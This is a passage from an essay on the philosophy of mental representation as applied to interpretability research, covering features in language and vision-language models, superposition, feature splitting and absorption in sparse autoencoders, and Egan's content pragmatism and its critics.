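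Even then, someone could widen the label to "mouth, or collar where a mouth might be". As with "coffee or coffin", the choice between an error and a disjunctive content depends on what the network does with the state. Suppose a user asks the model to make the dog's mouth blue. If the model recolours the collar, and stops doing so when the researchers switch the mouth feature off, then the feature led the model to mistake the collar for a mouth. If the model recolours the right curve and describes the collar correctly, the activation caused no error. It might then be better to say that the feature represents a possible mouth, because the collar could still have been a mouth given what the model had read by that point.

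### Recognising a smile and drawing one

The eye and mouth features respond to parts of a drawing in the model's input. Anthropic distinguishes these perceptual features from what it calls motor features, which promote particular words. The "say smile" feature, for example, is active on tokens that "smile" often follows. In the ASCII face, it was active just before the smile, whereas a feature that recognises smiles should be active on the smile itself.

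To test whether such features affect drawing, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the SVG code for a yellow smiling face and asked for something in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew nearly the same face. When they steered the "say smile" feature negatively, it drew a frown, and at half that strength it drew a straight mouth. Steering the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Amplifying a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle to the SVG face, and amplifying a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles.

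The smile in the original code shows why this is more than a matter of vocabulary. Its mouth is a curve from the point (30, 60) to the point (70, 60), bent towards a third point at (50, 80). Halfway along, the height of the curve is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{4}(60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80) + \tfrac{1}{4}(60) = 70.$$

SVG measures vertical position down from the top, so the middle of the mouth is 10 units lower than its corners, which makes a smile. If the model wrote 60 instead of 80, the mouth would be straight, and if it wrote 40, the middle would rise to 50 and the face would frown. A feature that promoted only the word "smile" would not affect which number the model writes. The label "say smile" is therefore too narrow, although it correctly describes the words the feature promotes.

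The frown is weaker evidence about the feature's content than it looks. In a standard sparse autoencoder, a feature's activation is never negative, so pushing it below zero puts the model in a state that the feature would not produce by itself. The result shows that the direction affects how the mouth curves, but not that the feature represents the whole range from frowns to smiles. Amplifying the feature on a face with a straight mouth would test the label more directly.

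Anthropic found motor features more effective for steering than perceptual ones. Arad and colleagues likewise found that features with a strong effect on the output are better for steering. Two features with labels about smiles may therefore need different tests. A perceptual feature should be active on smiles in several formats, while a motor feature should make the model produce smiles in several formats. A feature that passes one test may fail the other. For example, the mouth feature that was active on the collar might do little to make the model draw mouths.

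### Features of models that take in pictures

The drawings in Anthropic's experiments were all text. Vision–language models also take in photographs, which an image encoder turns into tokens that the language model processes along with the words. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied circuit tracing to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which uses 256 tokens for each image. They found that features combining what something looks like with what it means appeared only from around layer 20 of 34. Most earlier features dealt with either images or text. Similarly, in the medial temporal lobe, responses to several kinds of input were more common in later stages.

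One experiment used the unfinished sentence "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. The researchers suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance and activated those they had found for a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer then switched to Earth. This is good evidence that the features carry the planet's identity to the answer. But both sets of features came from pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that a written mention of Earth would use the same features.

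The late layers also contained features that responded to sea otters, seals and beavers. Yang and colleagues take these to reflect visual similarity, because the animals belong to different categories. But all three are furry mammals that swim, so the features could also represent how the animals live. Testing them on a photograph of a hippopotamus, which spends its days in water but looks nothing like an otter, could help to decide between these interpretations. If the features also responded to the written word "beaver", visual similarity would be a poor explanation. Yang and colleagues studied only one model and relied on human experts to label its features. They also found that the maps showing which part of an image a token came from were often hard to read.

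### When one label covers every format

A label that covers several formats can conceal separate triggers, and a score may not reveal them. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted features of CLIP models by whether images or text activated them more. They used $m$ pairs of an image and a caption. If a feature's activation on pair $i$ is $a_i$ for the image and $b_i$ for the caption, its score is

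$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{a_i}{a_i + b_i}.$$

A feature counted as cross-modal if its score was within one standard deviation of the average for all features. Most features qualified, as expected, because about two-thirds of any bell-shaped distribution lies in that range.

The score also can't distinguish a shared content from two separate ones. Suppose one feature has an activation of 5 on every image and caption in four pairs. Each ratio is 0.5, so $R$ is 0.5. Another feature has an activation of 5 on the first two images and the last two captions, and zero elsewhere. Its ratios are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $R$ is again 0.5. But the second feature never responds to both an image and its own caption, so nothing suggests that it responds to the same thing in both formats.

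The pictures and captions that activate a real feature can lack an obvious shared content. One feature that Yan and colleagues classed as mainly visual was most active on pictures of things that were partly ocean blue. The captions that most activated it included ones about snow, a red leather belt and a drum on a white background. "Water and winter" would fit some of the pictures and some of the captions without explaining either set. A feature that they classed as mainly textual is harder to judge. It responded to captions about couples embracing and to pictures that mostly showed couples or people in red. Testing it on pictures of couples in grey and of people alone in red would show whether "couples" is enough to explain both the captions and the pictures.

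Words can also account for a response that seems to come from a picture. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied features of a language model that other researchers had trained further on images. They compared each feature's direction before and after this training, and picked those that were active on images and had changed direction most. These made up about 5 per cent of the total, a figure that depends on their choice of cutoff.

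Some features were more active when the model answered questions about where things were, but they might have been responding to words such as "left" and "behind" in the questions. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore replaced each question with a general request, such as one to describe the objects' positions, and kept only the features that were still active. This excludes features that need a particular word like "left", but not features that respond to any talk of position, because the new request mentions positions too. A stricter test would keep the words the same and change the picture, for example by moving a cup from the left of a plate to the right.

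A single label is better justified for the eye feature than for the blue feature, because "eye" explains why the feature is active in each format and also applies to untried formats. Researchers could draw the same face in another graphics language and check whether the feature was active on the eyes but not the buttons. They could not predict the result from a list of "words for eyes, @ signs in ASCII faces and circles in SVG faces".

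They could also check whether the rest of the network uses the feature in the same way in every format. A single state differs most from the visex and the audex in this respect, because their outputs go to different systems. Researchers could record how active the eye feature is on the word "eye" in a story, then set it to that level on an ambiguous circle in SVG code. If the model then described the circle as an eye, the network would be using the feature in the same way in both formats. If changing the feature affected the model's answers about stories but never about drawings, a separate label for each format would be more accurate, even though the feature was active on eyes in both.

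## When states and contents do not match one to one

The label "eye" can cover everything that activates the eye feature, whatever the format. Many states are harder to label. A neuron may respond to both city names and date formats, which have nothing obvious in common, so one state seems to have several contents. Several states may also share one content, as when one feature responds to words that begin with a capital L and another to words that begin with a small l. A state may also cover only part of its content, as when a feature for words beginning with S stays inactive on the word "short". Theorists have to decide how much of this mismatch they can accept.

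### What an interpretation can tolerate

In 1992 Egan required an interpretation to map a system's states to suitable contents "in a fairly direct way", while admitting that it is notoriously hard to say what makes a mapping direct. Though vague, this requirement counts against some mappings, such as the very flexible ones that Sutter and colleagues fitted to networks with random weights. But many physical states can still share a content if the rest of the system treats them alike. The adder, for example, treats every voltage between 1.9 and 2.1 as the same type of state. Egan compares this grouping with genetics, where biologists group physical structures by the proteins they help to produce and ignore some of the underlying chemistry.

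Partial coverage is a form of idealisation, which Egan also allows. Addition applies to infinitely many numbers, so interpreting any real machine as an adder idealises it. For example, an adder that stores each number in eight binary digits can't go above 255. Given 200 and 100, it outputs 44 instead of 300, because it has no ninth digit to store the other 256. More exactly, it adds two numbers and subtracts 256 if the total is more than 255. "Addition" is a good enough description for someone who only adds small numbers, but a poor one for someone whose totals often pass 255. How much idealisation is acceptable therefore depends on how often the exceptions come up in the capacity being explained, and how much they matter there.

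When one state has several contents, it matters whether they belong to the same interpretation. Egan's unintended interpretation of a visual system as calculating batting averages is harmless, because we can ignore it when we explain how the system sees. A neuron that responds to both cities and dates is a harder case, because both responses occur while the model is doing the same task, predicting the next word. We can't dismiss either response as unintended when we explain how the model does this.

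### Five properties in two neurons

Neurons that respond to many unrelated things are called polysemantic (*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, 2022). *From Approximation to Emergence* describes one that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks.

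In one experiment, a network had to encode five properties of its input in two neurons and then recover them. When the properties were common, it kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four. At 90 per cent it kept all five, representing them as directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

The table shows how a regular pentagon would work, with invented names for the five properties. Each row gives the activations of the two neurons when only that row's property is present.

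| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| dates | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| program code | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| people's names | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| recipes | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic, since cities, dates and recipes all give it a positive activation. But each property produces a different pair of activations across the two neurons. A text about cities scores 1 along the direction for cities and 0.31 along each of the directions for dates and recipes. The two smaller scores are interference, which the network can remove by discarding any score of 0.31 or less.

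That remedy fails when a text contains both cities and program code. The activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, the same values that dates would produce at 62 per cent of their usual strength. Later layers can't distinguish the two cases from these neurons alone.

Such collisions are rare if the properties are rare. If each property is present in a tenth of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 8 per cent of texts. If each is present in half of them, the figure is 81 per cent. Larger networks also have much more room, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are in effect noisy simulations of much larger ones, but said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over.

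### Changing the state instead of the content

A theorist could give a polysemantic neuron a disjunctive label, such as "cities, dates or recipes", or change what counts as a state. In terms of Egan's adder, the second option means changing the realization function and not just the interpretation function. In the pentagon example, we can treat the five directions, instead of the two neurons, as the states. Each direction then has a single content.

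Egan's account allows these new states, but she regards vehicles as real parts of a system's causal organisation. A direction that had no effect on the network's behaviour would therefore not count as a vehicle, however neat its label.

Nobody knows the directions in a real network in advance, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for them, with partial success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of the features found this way come much closer than neurons to having a single content, and that some influence the model's behaviour. But states and contents still fail to match in other ways.

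One such mismatch is feature splitting, where a single feature in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always clear. In one autoencoder for Google's model Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words beginning with a lowercase l and another for words beginning with a capital L.

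To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier to recognise a letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. They scored it with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Chanin and colleagues counted an extra feature as part of a split if it raised the score by more than 0.03. They don't think splits like this one are necessarily a problem. Both features are easy to identify, and whether one feature for L or two is more useful depends on the purpose. Anyone who needs a single state for "starts with L" can count the two as one.

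### The feature that missed "short"

In the other, more troubling form of mismatch, a feature seemed to represent words that start with S but missed some of them. Its F1 score was 0.81, which a feature with perfect precision would get if it missed about a third of those words. It missed "short", for example, although the model could spell the word and a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations recognised its first letter.

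A different feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the classifier's direction for S as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active as the main feature normally was. It therefore contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature normally did. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for S over other letters fell sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the direction for S.

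In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. This happens because training a sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of its activations. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. With a separate feature for each, the word "short" produces two activations of 1, which add up to 2. A single feature of length 1 that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training favours the single feature.

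Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment where they chose the true properties themselves. When four properties occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each. They then changed the data so that one property occurred only when another was present, just as "short" occurs only when a word starts with S. The feature for the more general property was no longer active when the more specific property was present.

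The language model still gets the first letter of "short" right even though the "starts with S" feature does not activate on it, so the inactive feature is not an error by the model. The label "starts with S" is an idealisation, like "addition" for the eight-bit adder. A label that listed the exceptions would predict the activations better, but it would be long and look arbitrary. The simple label is good enough for a rough idea of what a layer encodes, but not for using a feature to detect bias or deception, an application that worries Chanin and colleagues. If the feature is inactive, the behaviour may be absent, or a more specific feature may have absorbed that case.

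Changing the autoencoder's settings doesn't solve the problem. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, and less sparse ones had features with higher recall but lower precision. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect.

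Researchers also have to decide how many of the relevant cases a feature must cover before a label applies to it. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents an autoencoder designed to learn hierarchies of features, uses the same tests and takes a feature to represent a first letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. A feature with perfect precision could meet this threshold while missing more than 70 per cent of the words that start with the letter. The threshold may be reasonable for comparing autoencoders, but it would be very lenient for a detector.

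### Larger autoencoders and the parts of "Einstein"

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that such a canonical set of features would have to be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no feature could be broken down into others.

The test for completeness used eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Features from a larger autoencoder were added to a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, the new feature had supplied missing information. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and its reconstruction now included it twice.

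The result depended largely on the cosine similarity between the new feature's direction and the closest existing one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. New features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to help. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest autoencoder's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the rise in the larger one. The smallest autoencoder had therefore left out some features rather than merging them all into broader ones.

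To find out whether features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 existing features. It represented each feature using, on average, about four of its 2,304 units. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of a feature's parts and had it pick the feature from five candidates. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

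The parts resembled features from smaller autoencoders, so larger ones seem to sometimes combine what smaller ones keep separate. This happens because autoencoders are trained for sparsity, which means having few features active at once. In Leask and colleagues' example, an autoencoder with a feature for each combination of colour and shape needs only one active feature for a blue square, instead of one for "blue" and another for "square".

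These results are good evidence against the idea that making autoencoders larger will eventually produce a canonical set. They are weaker evidence about what any given feature is made of, because the parts account for only 55 per cent of the variation in the features' directions. The Einstein feature may therefore include a good deal that isn't on the list. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

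A feature can also have a useful label even if it can be broken into parts. "Einstein" is a good content for explaining how a model answers a question about relativity, though the parts might be more useful for explaining why the model confused Einstein with another German physicist.

### Ten features or one curve

In these cases, researchers divide the same activity into more or fewer features, and sometimes they can describe it without separate features. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Suppose each line can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" makes 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the character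 count.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found ten features whose activity depended on the number of characters so far in the line. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges grew wider as the count rose. At most counts, two features were active.

They also averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. As the count rises, the activations move along the curve.

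The activity therefore has two good descriptions. It can be described as ten states that jointly represent the count, since a count of 50 activates two features and neither specifies it alone. It can also be described as a single state whose position on a curve gives the count. The ten features reconstruct the curve quite closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, so the curve is slightly more accurate but the features are still a good description.

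Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses this activity. Removing the six dimensions seriously impaired only the model's predictions of line breaks. In another test, they replaced the part of the activity that encoded a count of 42 with the average for some other count, and this changed whether the model started a new line. Both results support the content "number of characters in the line". Neither result favours describing the activity as ten features over describing it as one curve, because on either description, changing this activity should change the model's count.

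Not every description that fits is equally good. A linear formula could predict the count from the model's activations almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect), even though the averages show that the model represents the count along a strongly curved path. The formula can be used to read off the count, but it doesn't describe how the model arranges it.

The choice between features and the curve depends mostly on what a researcher is doing. The features came from a general search, so nobody had to know beforehand that the model was counting characters. The curve makes it easier to explain how the model then detects that the end of the line is near. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, in effect rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line's width. Describing the same step with features requires listing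 many separate interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But they could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to plot, and knowing that would be much harder for a subject like Einstein.

### Area MT and context

In both of Gurnee and colleagues' descriptions, the activity represents a character count. Some philosophers argue that what a part of the brain represents can change from one situation to another. Their main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists usually associate with motion. Its cells respond to things moving in particular directions, but many also respond to depth.

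The philosopher Daniel Burnston discusses such cases in the 2015 dissertation *Perceptual Context and the Nature of Neural Function*, which criticises "absolutism", the view that each brain area performs the same single function in every context. Burnston instead proposes contextualism, the view that brain areas have functions that distinguish them from one another, but what an area does at a given moment depends on what else is happening in the brain and the surroundings. Madary, in *Placing Area MT in Context*, uses experiments on MT to challenge the related claim that activity there has the same content as the experience of seeing motion.

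This differs from superposition. In the pentagon example, each direction keeps the same content, and looking at both neurons usually shows which property is present. If Burnston is right, looking at more cells in MT might not be enough. Neuroscientists could investigate this by recording many cells while an animal judges motion in one task and depth in another. If the pattern across the cells differed between motion and depth, dividing the activity more finely might give each pattern one content. If the same pattern went with motion in one task and depth in the other, they would need to know the task to assign a content.

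An absolutist might reply that MT always performs the same computation and merely applies it to different things, as the visex and the audex do. Burnston rejects this reply too, citing computational models of MT. This matters for Egan because she expects cognitive contents to vary with the task but relies on the mathematical description staying the same.

She could answer that the context is one more input to a single function. For example, a cell's output might be $wm + (1-w)d$, where $m$ is a signal about motion, $d$ is a signal about depth, and the context sets $w$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The function stays the same, although an output of 5 may reflect motion in one context and depth in another. But we can predict very little from the formula until someone explains how the context sets $w$. If every new context needed its own explanation, there would be little advantage in calling it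 one function.

### One correct division or several

Many AI researchers suspect there is a correct way to divide a network's activity, even if nobody has found it yet. One reason, given by Elhage and colleagues, is that "cat" and "car" seem to be real units, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of them. Yet if the directions for "cat" and "car" are at right angles, either pair can describe every activation exactly.

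The two pairs differ in how many units they use to represent a picture. A picture of a cat takes one activation of 1 with the first pair, but two activations of about 0.71 with the second. If cats and cars rarely appear together, "cat" and "car" give the simpler description of almost every picture that contains either one. That simplicity depends on the data, not on anyone's preferences. Elhage and colleagues add that the same properties appear repeatedly in different models.

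They also suggest defining a real unit as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Bereska and Gavves's review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), similarly describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger one with a single concept for each neuron. If so, splitting and absorption may only show that sparse autoencoders are poor at recovering the larger network. Chanin and colleagues' small experiment supports this possibility, because the autoencoder missed a correct division that they had built into the data.

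Nobody has built the properties into a real language model, and nobody can inspect the larger network that it supposedly compresses. It is also unclear how large that network should be. One network might devote a neuron to words starting with L, and a larger one might have separate neurons for capital and lowercase L. If the units keep changing as the network grows, the definition doesn't pick out a single set.

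Williams and colleagues question the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the correct one. A neuron's firing is a simple event in an explanation of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. On this view, feature splitting is an anomaly only if one assumes there must be a single right level of detail. They would judge each decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

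The comparison with biology suits splitting, since broad and narrow features are rather like organs and cells. It does not support "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which are at the same level of detail as "cat" and "car" and are worse for most purposes. For instance, switching off "cat plus car" would interfere with the processing of both animals and vehicles. A pluralist can therefore reject many divisions without believing that only one is correct.

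Williams and colleagues want to separate real obstacles from artefacts of the way researchers describe a network. One way to do this is to ask whether a simple rule leads from one division to another. The features for capital and small L pass this test, because combining them gives "starts with L". The ten counting features also pass, because blending neighbouring features gives a point close to the curve. The S feature fails, because to recover "starts with S" from it, a researcher would have to find "short" and every other specific feature that had taken over some of its cases. Absorption therefore looks like a real obstacle, even for a pluralist, while the split between capital and small letters looks like a harmless choice about how much detail to use.

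Better methods may eventually help decide between the two views. If a network has one correct division, methods that avoid absorption should increasingly agree on the same features, whatever their size and training objective. If Williams and colleagues are right, some differences will remain even among methods that work well, and researchers will still have to choose according to what they want to explain. Leask and colleagues' results fit both views, because they come from a kind of autoencoder known to combine and absorb features.

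## Whether contents are chosen or discovered

Choosing how to divide a brain or a network into states does not settle what each state represents. Some philosophers think the answer can be discovered, while others think it depends partly on what someone wants to explain. Experiments on neural networks can resolve part of this dispute, because researchers can change a state and see how the network's behavior changes.

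### Three positions

Realists hold that facts about a system fix what its states represent, whether or not anyone is trying to explain the system. Most realists want to describe those facts without any notion of meaning. In *Content Pragmatism Defended*, Coelho Mollo (2017) describes Tyler Burge as an exception. Burge thinks a successful science can treat representation as basic, much as physics treats its fundamental entities.

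A realist can allow some indeterminacy. Orlandi argues that our inability to say exactly what a toad's cells represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. A barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but what it measures and where determine which it is, so nobody has to choose once it is in a cockpit.

On Egan's pragmatic view, facts about the system rule out most candidate contents, and the purposes of whoever is explaining the system decide among the rest. Egan's summary of *Deflating Mental Representation* adds that no special relation links a state to what it represents, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none.

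Noam Chomsky leaves content out of the theory. In a passage that Matthen discusses, Chomsky compares internal representations to the mental image of a rotating cube, which could be caused by a real cube, a quick series of pictures or imagination. Chomsky sees no need to look for a further relation between the image and the world, and confines talk of content to "the informal presentation, intended for general motivation". Matthen finds it hard to understand what an image of a cube could be on this view. Egan borrows Chomsky's distinction between a theory and its informal presentation, but she thinks the presentation is important because people want science to explain seeing and reaching as they ordinarily understand them.

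Eliminativists go further than Chomsky and expect scientists to stop mentioning content once the sciences of the mind mature. Some hold this view only about beliefs and desires, while others hold it about every internal state.

### Whether pragmatism is a separate position

Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that pragmatism turns into one of its rivals when its details are spelled out. Her first objection is that explanatory aims have contents too. A scientist who wants to explain toad vision is thinking about toads, not geese. If that aim helps determine what the toad's cells represent, something must give the aim its own content. A pragmatist who leaves this unexplained seems to treat content as a basic feature of the world, which is a form of dualism.

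Egan replied in the online discussion that her account covers only the contents that cognitive scientists assign to parts of a system, not the thoughts of whole people. Coelho Mollo accepts that this leaves something unexplained, but points out that the pragmatist doesn't have to be a realist about thoughts either. Daniel Dennett, for example, holds roughly that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational believer. The reply does mean that the pragmatist relies on human thought to explain simple states, whereas most philosophers have hoped to understand simple states first and use them to explain human thought.

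Neander then asks whether science will always need content. If it won't, pragmatism only postpones eliminativism. If it will, she sees little reason to deny that content is real. Egan expects the need to last as long as people see themselves as rational creatures who solve problems and make mistakes. Coelho Mollo agrees, and so has to explain why content isn't real when other things the science needs, such as computational mechanisms, are. Coelho Mollo answers that about forty years of attempts to reduce content to natural relations have had little success, while accounts of physical computation look more promising, but grants that pragmatism would lose most of its motivation if a reduction succeeded. The lack of success so far is a reasonable ground for caution, but it supports pragmatism only as the better option for now.

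Neander's remaining objection is that a realist can accept different contents for different purposes. If "food" suits one way of explaining behaviour and "worm-like" suits another, perhaps the state really has each content relative to a method of explanation. She also doubts that the purposes conflict as often as Egan suggests. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what toads eat, but the toad doesn't need that concept. The T5-2 cells help the toad locate its target as well as recognise it, but this only adds location to their content. The state can then be right about what the target is but wrong about where it is.

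Coelho Mollo concedes that varied attributions prove nothing by themselves. Pragmatism's distinctive claim is that there is no further fact about what the state represents. Coelho Mollo also concedes William Ramsey's point that a component like the visex or the audex may have a quite determinate content in its actual organism, even if it would have a different content in another. The pragmatist therefore needs cases in which the same kind of state, in the same kind of organism and surroundings, receives different contents only because theorists' interests differ. Coelho Mollo calls this largely an empirical hypothesis. Burnston's examples from area MT only partly fit, because the animal's task changes in them, and a realist can accept that a state's content changes with the task.

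In the same discussion, Neander said that if Egan's account was only about how cognitive scientists assign contents, it was not clear how much the two of them disagreed. Egan then confirmed that she was not proposing a theory of the real nature of content.

### Shea's causes of success

Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* is realist, and it begins with what a system's behaviour achieves. An outcome is a "task function" if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if something explains why the system came to produce it or keeps doing so. The explanation could be natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to the organism's own survival, or a designer's intention.

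The system also has to exploit some relation between its internal states and the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, as in a map. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, and the rat uses this to work out routes. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition has what Shea calls an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task.

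Egan objected, using the frog as her example, that "unmediated" only reflects a preference for short explanations. Shea answers with a rat in a maze. With one of its place cells firing, the rat sees food from location L, sets off in a certain direction and reaches it, and the reward makes it more likely to do the same again. The firing correlates with being at L, with being at a place with a little black dot on the floor, and with seeing certain landmarks at certain angles. Only being at L makes that direction the right one. The dot could help explain the rat's success only with the extra information that a rat near the dot is probably at L. In the same way, the frog gets fed because it catches a fly, not because the fly is black. Shea compares this with a set of scales, which tips because of an object's mass, even though heavier objects are often bigger.

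This is a good answer to the charge that "unmediated" just means "short". We could wipe the dot off the floor, and the rat's route would still lead to the food. But some choice remains. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the cause of the frog's success is a fly or a nutritious flying object. The fly's dark colour also helps to make the frog's cells fire. Neander's theory bases content on the causes of the firing, while Shea's bases it on the causes of success. Egan could therefore say that Shea has moved the theorist's choice to an earlier step. Shea could answer that the purpose of representation is to explain success.

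Shea's theory sets stricter requirements for states in the middle of a process. Suppose an animal learns to reach for moving objects. One set of its states correlates with the colours of surfaces and another with motion at particular points, and together they cause a state that correlates with the direction a whole object is moving. The earlier states must represent conditions that together make that direction likely, and the way these conditions make it likely must correspond to the way the states cause one another. Many correlations that look acceptable when a state is considered alone would fail these requirements.

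Egan also objects that the correlations and the internal states explain the animal's success even if nobody calls the states representations. Shea argues that content is needed to group the many different inputs that lead to the same result. Egan replies that the internal state already groups them, because they all cause it. Shea responds that correlations alone don't explain why some outcomes count as successes, and that anyone who accepts the full set of causal facts is disputing only a label. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, but the two agree on nearly all the facts about the frog, so experiments on frogs are unlikely to settle it.

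### Finding states with the help of contents

Egan is a realist about internal states but not about their contents. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that these two views don't fit together, because neuroscientists use contents to find the states. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something, such as the start of a cue, provisionally treat the signal as representing it, and then revise both the signal and the content. They may begin with one cell's firing rate and end with the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole population. Mace and Roskies see no good reason to leave content out of the theory if it does so much to determine what counts as a state. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about states as well or a realist about contents.

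Egan accepts this description of the research but not the conclusion. She agrees that the correlation between the signal and the cue is part of the theory, and disputes only whether it determines a content independently of the theorist's interests. A provisional content can guide the search for a state without being an essential property of the state that is found. She adds that theorists want a theory to hold even in surroundings where the description that helped them find it no longer applies.

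William Bechtel raised a similar objection about place cells, arguing that decades of research on them makes little sense unless the scientists were trying to find out what the cells represent. Coelho Mollo also answers by separating discovery from justification. Scientists may need to assign contents to discover a mechanism, even if the evidence for the mechanism doesn't depend on those contents.

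Neural networks give Egan some support here, because researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without guessing what any unit represents. But the size and sparsity they choose still affect which states they find. Brains Blog's *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan* accepts that Egan's computational models may be approximately true, but argues that they are too idealised to justify realism about the states they describe, for example because they assume infinite precision.

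### Presidents and misleading images

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that mathematical content is no more determinate than content about edges or flies, even though Egan keeps it in the theory proper. The states of a machine that adds whole numbers from 1 to 9 could also stand for presidents of the United States in order of office. On that reading, the machine takes Jackson, the seventh, and Harrison, the ninth, and produces Lincoln, the sixteenth. Facchin finds no principled reason to say that the machine represents numbers rather than presidents.

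A state's content can be indeterminate even when the function the system computes is not. A NOT gate computes NOT whether high voltage stands for "true" or for "false". Connecting it to other gates doesn't settle what high voltage stands for, because one can swap "true" and "false" throughout the circuit and still have a consistent interpretation.

According to Shagrir, Egan replies in her book that such interpretations explain nothing, because mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organisation behind a capacity. This reply works well for the presidents, which describe the same pattern of causes as the numbers do, but less conveniently. According to the book's summary, there is little point in asking whether a brain structure really represents a vector. Orlandi reports that the book also compares mathematical content to measurement, since we describe a temperature as 20°C without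 supposing that the object contains a number.

Orlandi remarks, though, that if the numbers are like a temperature scale, it is less clear why Egan should call them contents at all. Coelho Mollo recommends dropping the contents and describing the mechanism simply as computing a function.

Facchin also argues that a network's mathematical description can't explain why different classifiers make the same mistakes on adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for people to see that make a classifier confidently give the wrong label. An image that fools one classifier often fools others in the same way, although their weights are different. Facchin concludes that the available explanations of these shared errors rely on cognitive contents. In 2019, for example, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers rely on properties of images that help to predict the right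 label but that a slight change can disrupt.

This objection is less convincing. Networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function from images to labels, in which case it isn't surprising that they make the same errors. Egan puts facts like a correlation between faint patterns and labels in the ecological component, without saying that the network represents the patterns. Facchin anticipates this response and points out that the errors still transfer to classifiers trained on different images, but different sets of photographs may well contain the same faint patterns.

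### What a face cell represents

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standard for including content in a theory and argues that some research meets it. Under this standard, scientists must classify states partly by their contents, so that a change of content would be a change to the system. A natural relation must also determine those contents.

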